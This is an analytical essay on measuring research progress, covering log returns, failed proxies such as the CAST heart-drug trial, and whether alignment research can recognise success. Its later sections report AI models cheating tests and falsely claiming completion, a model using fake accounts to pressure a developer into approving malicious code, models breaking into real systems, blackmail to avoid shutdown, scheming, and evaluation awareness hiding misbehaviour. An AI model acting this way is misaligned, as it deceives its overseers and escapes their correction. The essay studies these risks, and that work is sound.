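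The slope in years doesn't depend on where the counting starts. Research that grows by 4% a year doubles in a little over 17 years, which gives about 3.1 years of life per doubling. A log-returns model therefore doesn't need a natural zero, as long as every step on the scale is worth the same.

Drug approvals are not equal units of progress. Scannell, in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, points out that an approval today isn't equivalent to one in the 1960s, although many productivity measures treat them as equal. New drugs also vary enormously in value. The mRNA vaccines against COVID let billions of people return to normal life, while most new drugs offer marginal benefits. American regulators approved 20 to 30 drugs a year until around 2010, and the number has roughly doubled since. But the number of patients eligible for each new drug has fallen,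 partly because companies now focus more on rare diseases. A slope based on approvals would make the increase look like a recovery, but at least part of it is a change in what one approval means.

### Output that is effort under another name

National accounts contain a clear example of an output measure that isn't separate from effort. Statisticians in most countries long valued public services such as schools and policing at what they cost, because nobody buys them at a market price. If a government spends 10% more on schools, after adjusting for inflation, the accounts record 10% more input and 10% more output, so measured productivity growth is zero however much the pupils learn. Some countries, including Britain, have since switched to more direct measures for part of these services, such as the number of pupils taught.

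Similarly, if every researcher writes two papers a year, doubling the researcher-years doubles the number of papers, however large the field gets. A funder who treated papers as progress would conclude that diminishing returns don't exist.

Bloom and colleagues avoid the mistake in medicine by counting publications as research effort, although they note that other studies have counted them as output. The 3.5-fold rise in cancer publications between 1975 and 2006 would be impressive growth in output, but they treat it as an increase in the effort that went into extending lives. When they counted only publications of clinical trials, the return per trial fell from more than 8 years of life per 100,000 people in 1985 to just over one in 2006.

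*Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (2024) also distinguishes knowledge from the number of papers. It found that knowledge grew linearly while the number of publications grew much faster, and that about 9% of scientific output accounted for about 91% of the knowledge. Those growth rates are consistent with log returns if publications are a fair measure of effort.

If pressure to publish leads each researcher to write more papers, paper counts overstate the growth in effort, and the slope comes out too low. Patents have a similar weakness. Erdil and colleagues note that economists use them as a measure of both input and output, and that a change in patent law can alter the number of filings even if research doesn't change.

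### Drugs that improved the proxy and raised deaths

Even an output with frequent observations, consistent units and a separate record of effort can be a poor proxy, or measurable stand-in, for the outcome people want. Medicine has a famous example of a proxy failing in this way.

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. Patients with more of these beats are more likely to die suddenly, so it seemed reasonable to expect that drugs which suppress them would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this in the late 1980s. Doctors first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo. The trial therefore compared drugs with placebo only in patients for whom the drug had already improved the proxy, the number of extra beats.

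The researchers stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients died. After an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991). The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from disturbed heart rhythm, but 43 patients on the drugs died this way, compared with 16 on placebo.

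*The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990) reports that the previous database on the two drugs covered more than 3,000 patients and contained no indication of the danger. When a heart patient dies, a doctor can't tell from that case alone whether the drug or the disease was responsible, so it took a comparison group to reveal the danger. A funder who had counted suppressed irregular heartbeats as progress would have estimated a positive slope for this research even though the drugs were killing people.

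Medicine still uses proxies, called surrogate endpoints, because waiting for patients to die or have strokes takes years. In *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) cite estimates that between 20% and 78% of trials use one as their main outcome, depending on the disease and the definition. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) based 45% of its new drug approvals between 2010 and 2012 on a surrogate, according to its *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*.

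Blood pressure is the standard example of a measure that successfully stands in for a later outcome. Many trials of different drugs found that lowering systolic blood pressure reduces the risk of stroke. A company with a new blood pressure drug can now run a smaller, shorter trial that measures blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes.

*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a companion to the guideline by Manyara and colleagues, says that researchers validating a surrogate should show an association both among individuals and across trials. For example, patients with higher blood pressure should have more strokes, and treatments with a larger effect on blood pressure should have a larger effect on strokes. CAST shows why the association across trials matters. Patients with extra heartbeats had a higher risk of death, but reducing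 the extra heartbeats with these drugs didn't reduce deaths.

Analysts test the association across trials by collecting trials that recorded both the surrogate and the real outcome, then calculating how closely the treatment effects on the two correlate. *End Point Surrogacy in First-Line Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia* applies the cut-offs of a German institute for health assessment, which treats a correlation of 0.7 or less as weak support and 0.85 or more as strong support. Researchers must have observed the real outcome many times before analysts can run this test.

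In practice, the evidence is often thinner. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* examined cancer appraisals by NICE, the body that advises England's health service on which treatments to fund. The 18 appraisals that relied on surrogates used 37 separate ones. Randomised trials supported 11 of these, observational studies supported 7, and clinical opinion supported 12. The remaining 7 had no supporting evidence. These gaps existed even though the real outcome, survival, is easy to recognise once it happens.

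The FDA can also grant accelerated approval on a surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. Evidence collected after approval then helps determine whether the surrogate did predict the benefit. This is a reasonable compromise when patients have few other options, but it depends on being able to see the outcome later and withdraw the drug.

A finding about a proxy in one setting may not apply in another. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended the CAST result from a narrow group of high-risk heart attack survivors to people with quite different heart conditions, for whom there was no direct evidence. Likewise, a surrogate that works for one type of treatment can fail for a treatment that acts by a different mechanism.

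Laboratory tests of drugs have a similar history. Scannell defines a test's predictive validity as how closely its ranking of candidate drugs matches the ranking that trials in patients would give. He argues that this generally matters more than testing tens or even hundreds of times as many candidates. Animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure had high predictive validity and led to good drugs. Once the patents expired, those drugs became so cheap that companies had little reason to keep researching the same diseases. Research moved to diseases such as Alzheimer's and advanced cancers, where the models are poor. As of 2018, about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials based on models that, according to Scannell, nearly everyone involved considers inadequate.

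If he is right, a field's proxies can get worse as it matures, because researchers finish the problems that have good tests and are left with those that don't. He also observes that healthy years of life gained, one of the most appealing measures of what drug research achieves, can't be measured precisely in practice, because drugs, surgery and diagnosis all change together. Analysts often have to choose between an outcome that matters and one they can observe well.

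Sometimes people want different outcomes. Like Fort and colleagues, Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* argues that research has held up, and it attributes the slow growth to markets. On that view, a funder who wants innovations and a funder who wants economic growth should use different slopes for the same research in the same decades.

### Blurred slopes and biased slopes

Every measure has some error, but some kinds of error do much more damage than others. Suppose true progress in a field rises by 2 points with each doubling of effort. One test measures it with random errors of about 3 points. Another has no random error, but researchers gradually learn what raises its scores, as an AI company might when it trains its models with a published alignment benchmark in mind. This tuning adds 3 points to the score per doubling without any real progress.

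| Doublings of effort | True progress | Test with random error | Test with tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 52 | 50 |
| 1 | 52 | 49 | 55 |
| 2 | 54 | 55 | 60 |
| 3 | 56 | 59 | 65 |
| 4 | 58 | 55 | 70 |
| **Slope of the best-fitting line** | **2** | **1.6** | **5** |

The test with random error gives a slope of 1.6, which is off only by chance, though the test looks worse because its scores jump around and fall at the last doubling. If its random errors have a standard deviation of 3 points, a slope estimated from five scores has a standard error of about 0.95. Twenty scores spread over the same levels of effort would cut that to about 0.47, and with enough scores the estimate would approach 2.

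More scores wouldn't help with tuning. The new points would all lie on the same straight line with a slope of 5, which might make a funder trust them more. The estimate of k would be 7.2 instead of the correct 2.9, so the funder would expect each extra researcher to contribute two and a half times as much as they do.

The regression can't separate progress from tuning either, because it is fitted only to their sum. A slope of 5 points per doubling could be 2 from progress and 3 from tuning, or 5 from progress and none from tuning. It could also be a loss of 1 point hidden by 6 points of tuning, which would resemble what happened in CAST. To separate them, researchers need a separate observation of progress that the tuning hasn't affected. In medicine, researchers use deaths and strokes for this.

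Error that grows with effort can also make progress look smaller than it is. A larger field may find more faults because it searches harder, just as a hospital that screens more people finds more disease. If each doubling of effort adds 2 points of true progress but the additional faults found lower the score by 3, the measured slope is −1, and useful research appears to make things worse.

Random error in the count of *effort* pulls the slope towards zero instead of averaging out. With many observations spread evenly over the five levels in the table, and random errors of about 0.7 of a doubling in the effort count, a true slope of 2 would come out at about 1.6. Mistakes in counting researchers therefore tend to make research look less productive than it is. Tuning has the opposite effect, but there is no reason to expect the two to cancel.

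### Young fields and mature ones

So far the curve has been logarithmic, and the difficulty has been measuring its slope. But in Wagner-Döbler's data on mathematics and physics, a logarithm fitted the mature fields and a square root fitted the young ones. That difference has a large effect on what an extra researcher is worth.

When a field quadruples in size, the marginal value of effort falls to a quarter under log returns, where it is k/R, and to a half under square-root returns, where it is proportional to 1/√R. When the field grows 16-fold, marginal value falls to a sixteenth under log returns and a quarter under square-root returns. If returns actually follow the square-root rule, a funder who measured the value of an extra researcher when the field was small and then assumed log returns would undervalue further work by a factor of 2 after the field quadrupled and 4 after it grew 16-fold.

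A short record isn't enough to tell which curve applies. Under a square-root law, the gains from two successive doublings, starting from 100 researchers, differ by only 1.8 units, and ruling out a logarithm requires detecting that difference. If each measurement has a random error of 3 units, the standard error of the difference is more than 7. A field usually has few measurements when it is young, which is also when the choice between the two curves matters most for its funding.

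It is hard to know how much weight to put on the square root, because it comes from counting first-rate contributors. There are at least two reasons to share Cotton-Barratt's doubt about that proxy. First, someone who makes ten great discoveries counts the same as someone who makes one. Second, the first-rate contributors are also counted in the manpower used to measure effort, so the output isn't fully separate from the input.

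Wagner-Döbler found that other outputs of nineteenth-century mathematics, namely new formulas, theorems and axioms, showed constant or even increasing returns. He describes this as a kind of scientific mass production. A funder at the time who counted great mathematicians would have expected the next mathematician to contribute less than the last, but would have had no reason to expect this had they counted theorems instead.

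## Can alignment researchers tell whether they have succeeded?

Cardiologists learned that encainide and flecainide were dangerous by counting deaths. Alignment researchers need to check their own proxies in a similar way, against how an AI system behaves when it is capable of doing serious harm. There is a strong argument that nobody can observe this behavior safely in advance, but some researchers think they can learn enough from the systems already in use.

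### An outcome that nobody can stage

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) set out the argument most fully in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They ask how anyone could know whether the next generation of an AI system is scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

Developers could test whether an advanced system is aligned by giving it a real opportunity to cause serious harm and watching what it does, but if the system is scheming, the test would cause that harm. Researchers therefore study proxies, such as tests of honesty, measurements of a model's internal activity, and "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how far the results apply to a more capable system in a more dangerous situation.

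Alignment researchers' judgement of whether they have succeeded is hard to check. Bowkis and colleagues call this judgement a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", meaning one that has no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Capabilities researchers can check their progress more easily, because they can train a model, run it on a benchmark and adjust the training.

Scientists in other fields have often judged badly and recovered. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium supposed to carry light, until the Michelson–Morley experiments and special relativity made the idea untenable. They could recover because they could test their hypotheses. Psychologists find theirs harder to verify and have corrected their mistakes less well. In alignment, a mistake might not come to light until a misaligned system is released. Bowkis and colleagues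 conclude that at any given moment most alignment research could be right or most of it could be wrong, and people might be unable to tell which.

They expect this to get worse as AI systems do more of the research. Developers train models on human approval, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones that human reviewers miss. Current models already misreport their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reports having finished in 29% of samples. Those errors are fairly easy to catch today, but a model's mistaken conclusion about what an honesty test implies for its successor would be much harder to spot.

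### Ten papers that share an assumption

Even if every study is sound, somebody has to combine them into one estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new system isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave.

Suppose, for illustration, that we start with a 50% chance that the system is scheming. Each study is certain to come out clean if the system isn't scheming, and has a one in three chance of coming out clean if it is. If the studies are independent, ten clean results reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.002%.

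If there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and a wrong theory would make all ten studies come out clean even for a scheming system, then ten clean results leave a 9% chance of scheming. That is more than 5,000 times the earlier figure. Ninety more clean studies based on the same theory would leave the chance at 9%, but one clean study that didn't depend on the theory would reduce it to about 3%. A funder who counted clean results would see steady progress long after the uncertainty had stopped shrinking.

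Engineers face the same problem in safety-critical software. They can have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that if one version fails, the others outvote it. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that the calculated reliability depends on the versions failing independently, and that no experiment can confirm this independence at the very low failure rates that matter.

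AI companies have to combine evidence in this way too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives four reasons for thinking that the company hasn't missed severe, pervasive misalignment in its models: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with adversarially designed training, the training these models received, and its assessment of the models themselves. The reasons don't look fully independent. For example, if models can hide misalignment from Anthropic's assessments, both the assessment of the new models and the good record of the old ones are weaker evidence.

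### What a clean test record can prove

Testing on a large scale might seem to avoid these judgements. If a system fails each trial independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, and p is small, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is about e^(−np). This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, because ln 0.05 is about −3. So after n trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. At that rate, a product that people use a billion times a day would still fail a thousand times a day. That might be acceptable for rude answers, but not for attempts to disable human oversight.

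Butler and Finelli at NASA applied this kind of calculation to flight-control software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, seeing even one failure would take more than a million years when testing a single copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies.

They also considered whether engineers could fix bugs as they found them and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.08% over six stages of debugging. The trend implied that each fix cut the failure rate to about a quarter, so the next bug took about four times as long to find. Engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The trend amounts to log returns, since each doubling of testing roughly halves the failure rate. So even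 when the slope is known, the goal can be too far away for anyone to confirm reaching it. Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that people can scientifically claim only relatively modest levels of reliability for software.

AI companies have one big advantage over aircraft engineers because they can run huge numbers of copies of a model cheaply. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an automated scan of about 481 million transcripts, most of them from training and testing. Finding no failures in that many transcripts would put the failure rate below about one in 160 million, so the number of trials is no longer the main obstacle.

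But the 3/n rule also requires the trials to be independent and representative of real use, and the checker to recognise every failure. A thousand variations on one scenario aren't a thousand independent trials. If the checker catches only a tenth of failures, three million trials with no detected failures give the same bound as 300,000 with a perfect checker. Butler and Finelli noted that even for ordinary software, deciding whether an answer is correct can take much longer than producing it.

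A mathematical proof would avoid the need for so many trials, but computer scientists have found limits on proof too. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites results by Agarwal that no general procedure can decide whether a sufficiently expressive system is aligned on every possible input, and that finite observations can't generally certify it either. These are worst-case results, so it may still be possible to prove something useful about a restricted system, such as one that can take only approved actions.

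### Models that recognise a test

A language model may detect clues that it is being tested, such as an implausible scenario, and behave differently than it would in ordinary use. If it does, the trials don't represent its ordinary behavior, however many are run. Flight-control software doesn't have this problem, because it responds to the same inputs in the same way in a laboratory and in an aircraft.

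Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test and otherwise fails at its real-world rate. If it recognises the test in 99% of trials, only 30,000 of three million clean trials provide evidence about that rate, and the upper bound on it rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. If it recognises every test, the trials provide no bound. To correct for this, testers would have to know how often the model recognises a test, and its output may not show this.

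The evidence is mixed on how much models' awareness of being tested affects the results. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, describes a reassuring case. While developing Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic removed a training dataset that it found was making the model much more aware of being tested. The finished model was less aware of tests and also less misaligned. If awareness had mainly been hiding bad behaviour, measured misalignment should have gone up. The model's training also changed in other ways, so this wasn't a clean experiment. Leike's best guess is that test awareness has some effect on the results, but a minor one compared with the real progress Anthropic made that year. He says he can't speak for other companies' models.

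Other evidence from 2026 is less reassuring. Großmann cites an experiment in which Deckenbach and colleagues trained models on texts describing evaluation procedures. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. Companies' training data includes published research about evaluations, so something similar could happen unintentionally.

During an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to better training or the models' awareness that they were being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

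Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In four incidents Anthropic disclosed in 2026, Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A model that thinks its targets are imaginary may be more willing to attack them. In some tests, it is therefore hard to know whether awareness makes the model look better or worse than it is.

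### What deployment reveals, and when

Deployment removes some of these problems because evidence from real use doesn't depend on how well a test represents that use. Deployment can also expose failures that no tester thought of, but somebody still has to notice them.

Anthropic's search for incidents shows that a model's misbehaviour can go unnoticed for months. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases of unauthorised access. That search missed a set of transcripts, and the company didn't discover a fourth case, from January, until August, even though the model had broken into another organisation's system and left a record of doing so. A later scan of 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious, which is good evidence about break-ins of this kind. But that scan began by looking for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which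 a model that subtly spoiled an alignment experiment wouldn't necessarily leave.

An absence of failures is also hard to interpret. A model may do no serious harm because it is aligned, because its safeguards work, or because it isn't capable enough. A scheming model might also wait to act until it was likely to succeed. In that case, a year without failures is just as likely with a scheming model as with an aligned one, so it shouldn't change anyone's estimate of which one they have.

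In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, then examined Anthropic's reasoning in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, the most detailed recent assessment. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training.

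METR's reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although METR says the company made no redactions.

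In its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR also judged it unlikely that Claude Opus 4 had misaligned reasoning that tests would miss, partly because the model wasn't capable enough. Limited capability is a good reason to think a particular model is safe, but it gets weaker as models become more capable. It also means a funder can't count years without a catastrophe as output from alignment research, because those years would probably have been uneventful with much less research.

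Even a year of real use without a failure supports only a modest forecast. If we start by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely, the chance of another year without a failure is only even. This assumes the failure rate stays the same, which is doubtful when companies replace their models every few months.

### Broken ciphers and unbroken ones

Cryptographers have long faced a similar problem. A successful attack on a cipher is easy to recognise, because the attacker can produce the secret key and anyone can check that it works. Experiments can show that the attacks tried so far have failed, but not that the cipher is secure.

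One example is SIKE, an encryption method meant to withstand quantum computers and built on a scheme from 2011. In July 2022, the American standards agency NIST advanced it to the fourth round of its competition for new standards. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered the key for one version in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor. Cryptographers had grown more confident in the scheme over eleven years, even though it was insecure the whole time.

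Alignment researchers are in a worse position than cryptographers. A cipher is a fixed, published procedure that works the same way for users and attackers, so evidence about it accumulates with each failed attack. Failed attacks on AI models are weaker evidence because companies keep releasing new models, and a model may behave differently when it recognises an attack.

Cryptographers also expect strangers to attack their work. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The study was a small pilot with a single coder, but the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check extends only to 28%. Navaie describes alignment as an "evidence-of-absence problem", in which researchers have to justify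 the claim that no unacceptable failure will occur, and recommends treating each safety claim as a conjecture that has to survive severe attempts to refute it. More outside attacks on alignment methods would help, although the history of SIKE suggests that even ten years of them might not be enough.

### Disagreement about what counts as solved

People also disagree about what they are trying to achieve. By a very demanding standard, alignment is solved when people can build a superintelligent system whose values are so reliably right that they would be happy to give it unlimited power. By a more modest standard, it is enough to build superintelligent agents, get most of the benefits from them and avoid a takeover, even if the agents don't share human values and have to be kept under control.

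Leike's goal is still more modest. He thinks today's researchers only have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research, and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. That model can then work on the harder problem of aligning superintelligence. Bowkis and colleagues want each generation of models to come with a well-calibrated estimate that the probability of scheming is low, which sets a standard for the evidence as well as for the system.

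Großmann argues that human values conflict and change, partly because of AI itself, so work on safety will never be finished. He also warns against judging alignment by results, since an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to cause none. If people decide what the developers "really" intended only after something goes wrong, they can call almost any bad outcome misalignment, so developers have to define the target in advance. The usual definition of alignment makes the developers' intentions the target. Under that definition, Großmann's point about conflicting values is weaker, but people still need to agree on how wide a range of situations the system has to handle.

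These standards could require very different amounts of research, so two people could agree on the results of every experiment so far and still disagree about whether the field is nearly finished or has hardly begun.

### The case for learning from deployed models

Some researchers think the argument from unmeasurable outcomes is much too pessimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. He argues that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure, because AI progress has been smooth and no single new model will gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British research funding agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming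 no further progress on alignment.

Leike has the best evidence for this view because he can point to specific failures that developers found and fixed. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 were deceptive at record rates, and Anthropic corrected most of this before release. In test scenarios, most models of that period were also willing to blackmail people who were about to shut them down. Anthropic responded by adding some supervised training examples, reinforcement learning prompts and synthetic data for its reward model. From Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards, this kind of misbehaviour fell to essentially zero in Anthropic's tests. Earlier in 2025, Leike had been worried enough about the trend to write an internal memo, which he says "didn't age well".

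Anthropic may have tuned its models to its own tests. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR says that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the benchmarks. But Leike says that users' impressions and other evaluations also improved, which tuning to a single test wouldn't explain.

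The response to the 2026 break-ins partly supports both sides. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins to poor operational security and two alignment problems, namely motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Within weeks of disclosing the first incidents, the company described changes it had made. But it had already described both alignment problems in documents about earlier models, so finding them hadn't been enough to get rid of them.

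Researchers also get feedback from model organisms, which are models they have deliberately made misaligned. Because they know what the misalignment is, they can check whether a detection method finds it or a training method removes it. Success doesn't prove that the method would work on misalignment that arose by accident, but researchers can discard methods that fail even in this easy case.

The rest of the case depends on each model being only slightly more capable than the last. Evidence about the old model should then be a good guide to the new one, and developers can use the old model to help check its successor. Leike expects that ordinary incremental improvements to current models will produce an automated alignment researcher, and that safeguards can improve along with the models. Human alignment researchers would still be able to understand the automated researcher's work, because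 it would be in their own field.

The safety of small steps depends on what happens after a mistake. Suppose each generation's safety assessment has a 99% chance of being right. Errors don't build up if developers notice the occasional bad generation and retrain it. But if a bad generation would go unnoticed and help approve its successors, safety depends on making no mistakes at all, and the chance of that over 20 generations is only about 82%.

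### Where the two sides part

The two sides largely agree about present models. Bowkis and colleagues accept that researchers can test their methods on systems weaker than humans, and that misalignment in these systems is often easy to catch because their intentions tend to appear in the text they produce. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025), another Anthropic researcher, considers most current models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones.

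They also agree that the work changes in an important way once people can no longer follow what the models do. Leike says developers are still doing alignment "on easy mode". After that point, he expects the work to feel like trying to raise the score on an evaluation that researchers can't look at and don't fully trust.

Leike disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues about whether researchers can safely hand alignment research over to AI. Leike thinks they can, because experts will be able to read what a human-level automated researcher produces. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that reading it is enough, since experts often misjudge this kind of work even when they understand every sentence. Leike concedes that Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on getting models to do hard fuzzy tasks, but he says decisions based on research taste take up only a very small part of the time spent on alignment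 research. Bowkis and colleagues reply that apparently routine work is full of such decisions. For example, a model that runs automated safety tests has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the scenario and how to interpret what happens.

Researchers could test part of this disagreement now. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a red team could prompt an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, while an AI-assisted blue team tries to find them. If blue teams reliably found nearly all the errors, Leike's plan would look much safer, at least against the kinds of error a red team would think to plant.

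## What happens to the model when success cannot be recognised?

The single-problem version of the log-returns model describes what someone believes before any work begins. Cotton-Barratt also shows how to revise those beliefs once work is under way, but only "if we would have been able to recognise success". Researchers who have spent z researcher-years without finding a solution can conclude that the difficulty is more than z only if they would have noticed one. Alignment researchers may not be able to recognise a solution, which would change what the model implies.

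Suppose alignment is a single problem whose difficulty lies between 100 and 100,000 researcher-years, with each factor of ten equally likely. These numbers are illustrative, as are the error rates for tests given later. The range covers three factors of ten, so before work begins, 1,000 researcher-years have a one in three chance of being enough, and 10,000 have a two in three chance. Within the range, each doubling of researcher-years adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success.

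### What one more researcher-year adds

If everyone knows after 1,000 researcher-years that the problem is still unsolved, they can rule out the bottom third of the range. The remaining probability covers difficulties from 1,000 to 100,000. Write z for the effort so far and y for the highest plausible difficulty. The chance that one more researcher-year solves the problem is

1 / (z ln(y/z)) = 1 / (1,000 × ln 100) = 1/4,605

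If nobody can tell whether the problem is solved, they can't rule out any of the range. The formula from before work began still applies, with x as the lowest plausible difficulty:

1 / (z ln(y/x)) = 1 / (1,000 × ln 1,000) = 1/6,908

The second figure is two-thirds of the first. This is because there is a one in three chance that the problem is already solved, in which case the extra researcher-year can't solve it. The gap widens as effort accumulates:

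| Cumulative effort (researcher-years) | Chance it is already solved, if nobody can tell | Chance per extra researcher-year, known to be unsolved | Chance per extra researcher-year, status unknown | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33% | 1/4,605 | 1/6,908 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 67% | 1/23,026 | 1/69,078 | 3 |
| 50,000 | 90% | 1/34,657 | 1/345,388 | 10 |

At any of these stages, the expected returns to further work are logarithmic in both cases, but the slopes differ. If the problem is known to be unsolved, the next doubling adds 15 points at 1,000 researcher-years and 30 points at 10,000, because less of the range remains. If its status is unknown, every doubling adds 10 points.

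This result depends on treating the difficulty as evenly spread over a range with a fixed upper limit. Cotton-Barratt also discusses the Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. Under it, the probability that the difficulty exceeds z is proportional to 1/z^α, so a larger shape parameter α makes the probability fall faster. Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen had proposed this distribution for forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to *New Paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), they wanted to predict when people would have a clear idea of how much progress was still needed, rather than when AGI would arrive.

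With a Pareto distribution, if a problem is known to be unsolved after effort z, each extra unit of effort has a chance of α/z of solving it. If α is 0.5 and the lowest plausible difficulty is again 100, each doubling of effort has a 29% chance of solving a problem that is known to be unsolved, whatever the effort so far. If researchers can't tell whether the problem has been solved, doubling the effort from 1,000 researcher-years adds 9 percentage points to the probability that it has been, and doubling it from 10,000 adds only 3. So under this distribution, returns are logarithmic only for people who can tell that they haven't succeeded yet.

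Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* shows how much an AGI forecast can depend on knowing that past attempts failed. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956. Each year this person learns how much effort has gone into AI, and whether anyone has built a program that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Davidson asks what they should have believed at the end of 2020 about the chance of AGI by 2036.

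Laplace's rule of succession starts with a 50% chance of success in the first year and lowers the yearly chance after each failure. For a person who gets a message each year saying that nobody has built AGI yet, the rule gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. If the messages had left out whether anyone had built AGI, the same rule would have made the person more than 98% sure that AGI already existed in 2020, with only a 0.3% chance of it arriving between then and 2036.

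Davidson considers the 50% starting point implausibly high, and his central choice is 1 in 300. That brings the two figures much closer together, to 4.2% with the news of failure and 3.5% without it. The news matters less because 64 years of failure would not much surprise someone who expected the problem to be hard. People who think alignment is fairly easy therefore lose the most when they can't tell whether it is solved.

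### Growing confidence with no results

In the example, the probability that alignment is solved rises from 33% at 1,000 researcher-years to 67% at 10,000 and 100% at 100,000, even if nobody sees a result. A funder who carefully recorded effort but could not check results would end up certain of success only because someone had chosen 100,000 as the upper limit.

Allowing for the chance that the problem has no solution helps only a little. A reader of the Global Priorities Project's copy of Cotton-Barratt's essay, *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, asked in the comments how long one should expect to practise a Harry Potter levitation spell before it worked. Cotton-Barratt suggested multiplying the value of the work by the probability that success is possible.

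Suppose we start with a 20% chance that alignment is impossible. If we know that research has not yet solved it, that chance rises to 27% after 1,000 researcher-years and 43% after 10,000. If nobody can tell whether the problem is solved, the chance stays at 20%. Our confidence that the problem has been solved still rises with effort, but it levels off at 80%.

Researchers also have to do more work if they can't tell when they have succeeded. In this example, they would need about 14,500 researcher-years on average if they could recognise a solution and stop there. If they couldn't, they would need all 100,000 to be certain of success, about seven times as many, and about 50,000 to be 90% confident.

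Cotton-Barratt's method for valuing an extra dollar of research counts two benefits, both of which depend on recognising success. The dollar brings the solution forward, and it frees up money that would otherwise have been spent on reaching it. He assumes that other funders continue "until the problem is solved", but they can stop at that point only if they know it has been solved. Losing the freed-up money would not ruin the estimate, since he expects that benefit rarely to change the answer by more than a factor of 2.

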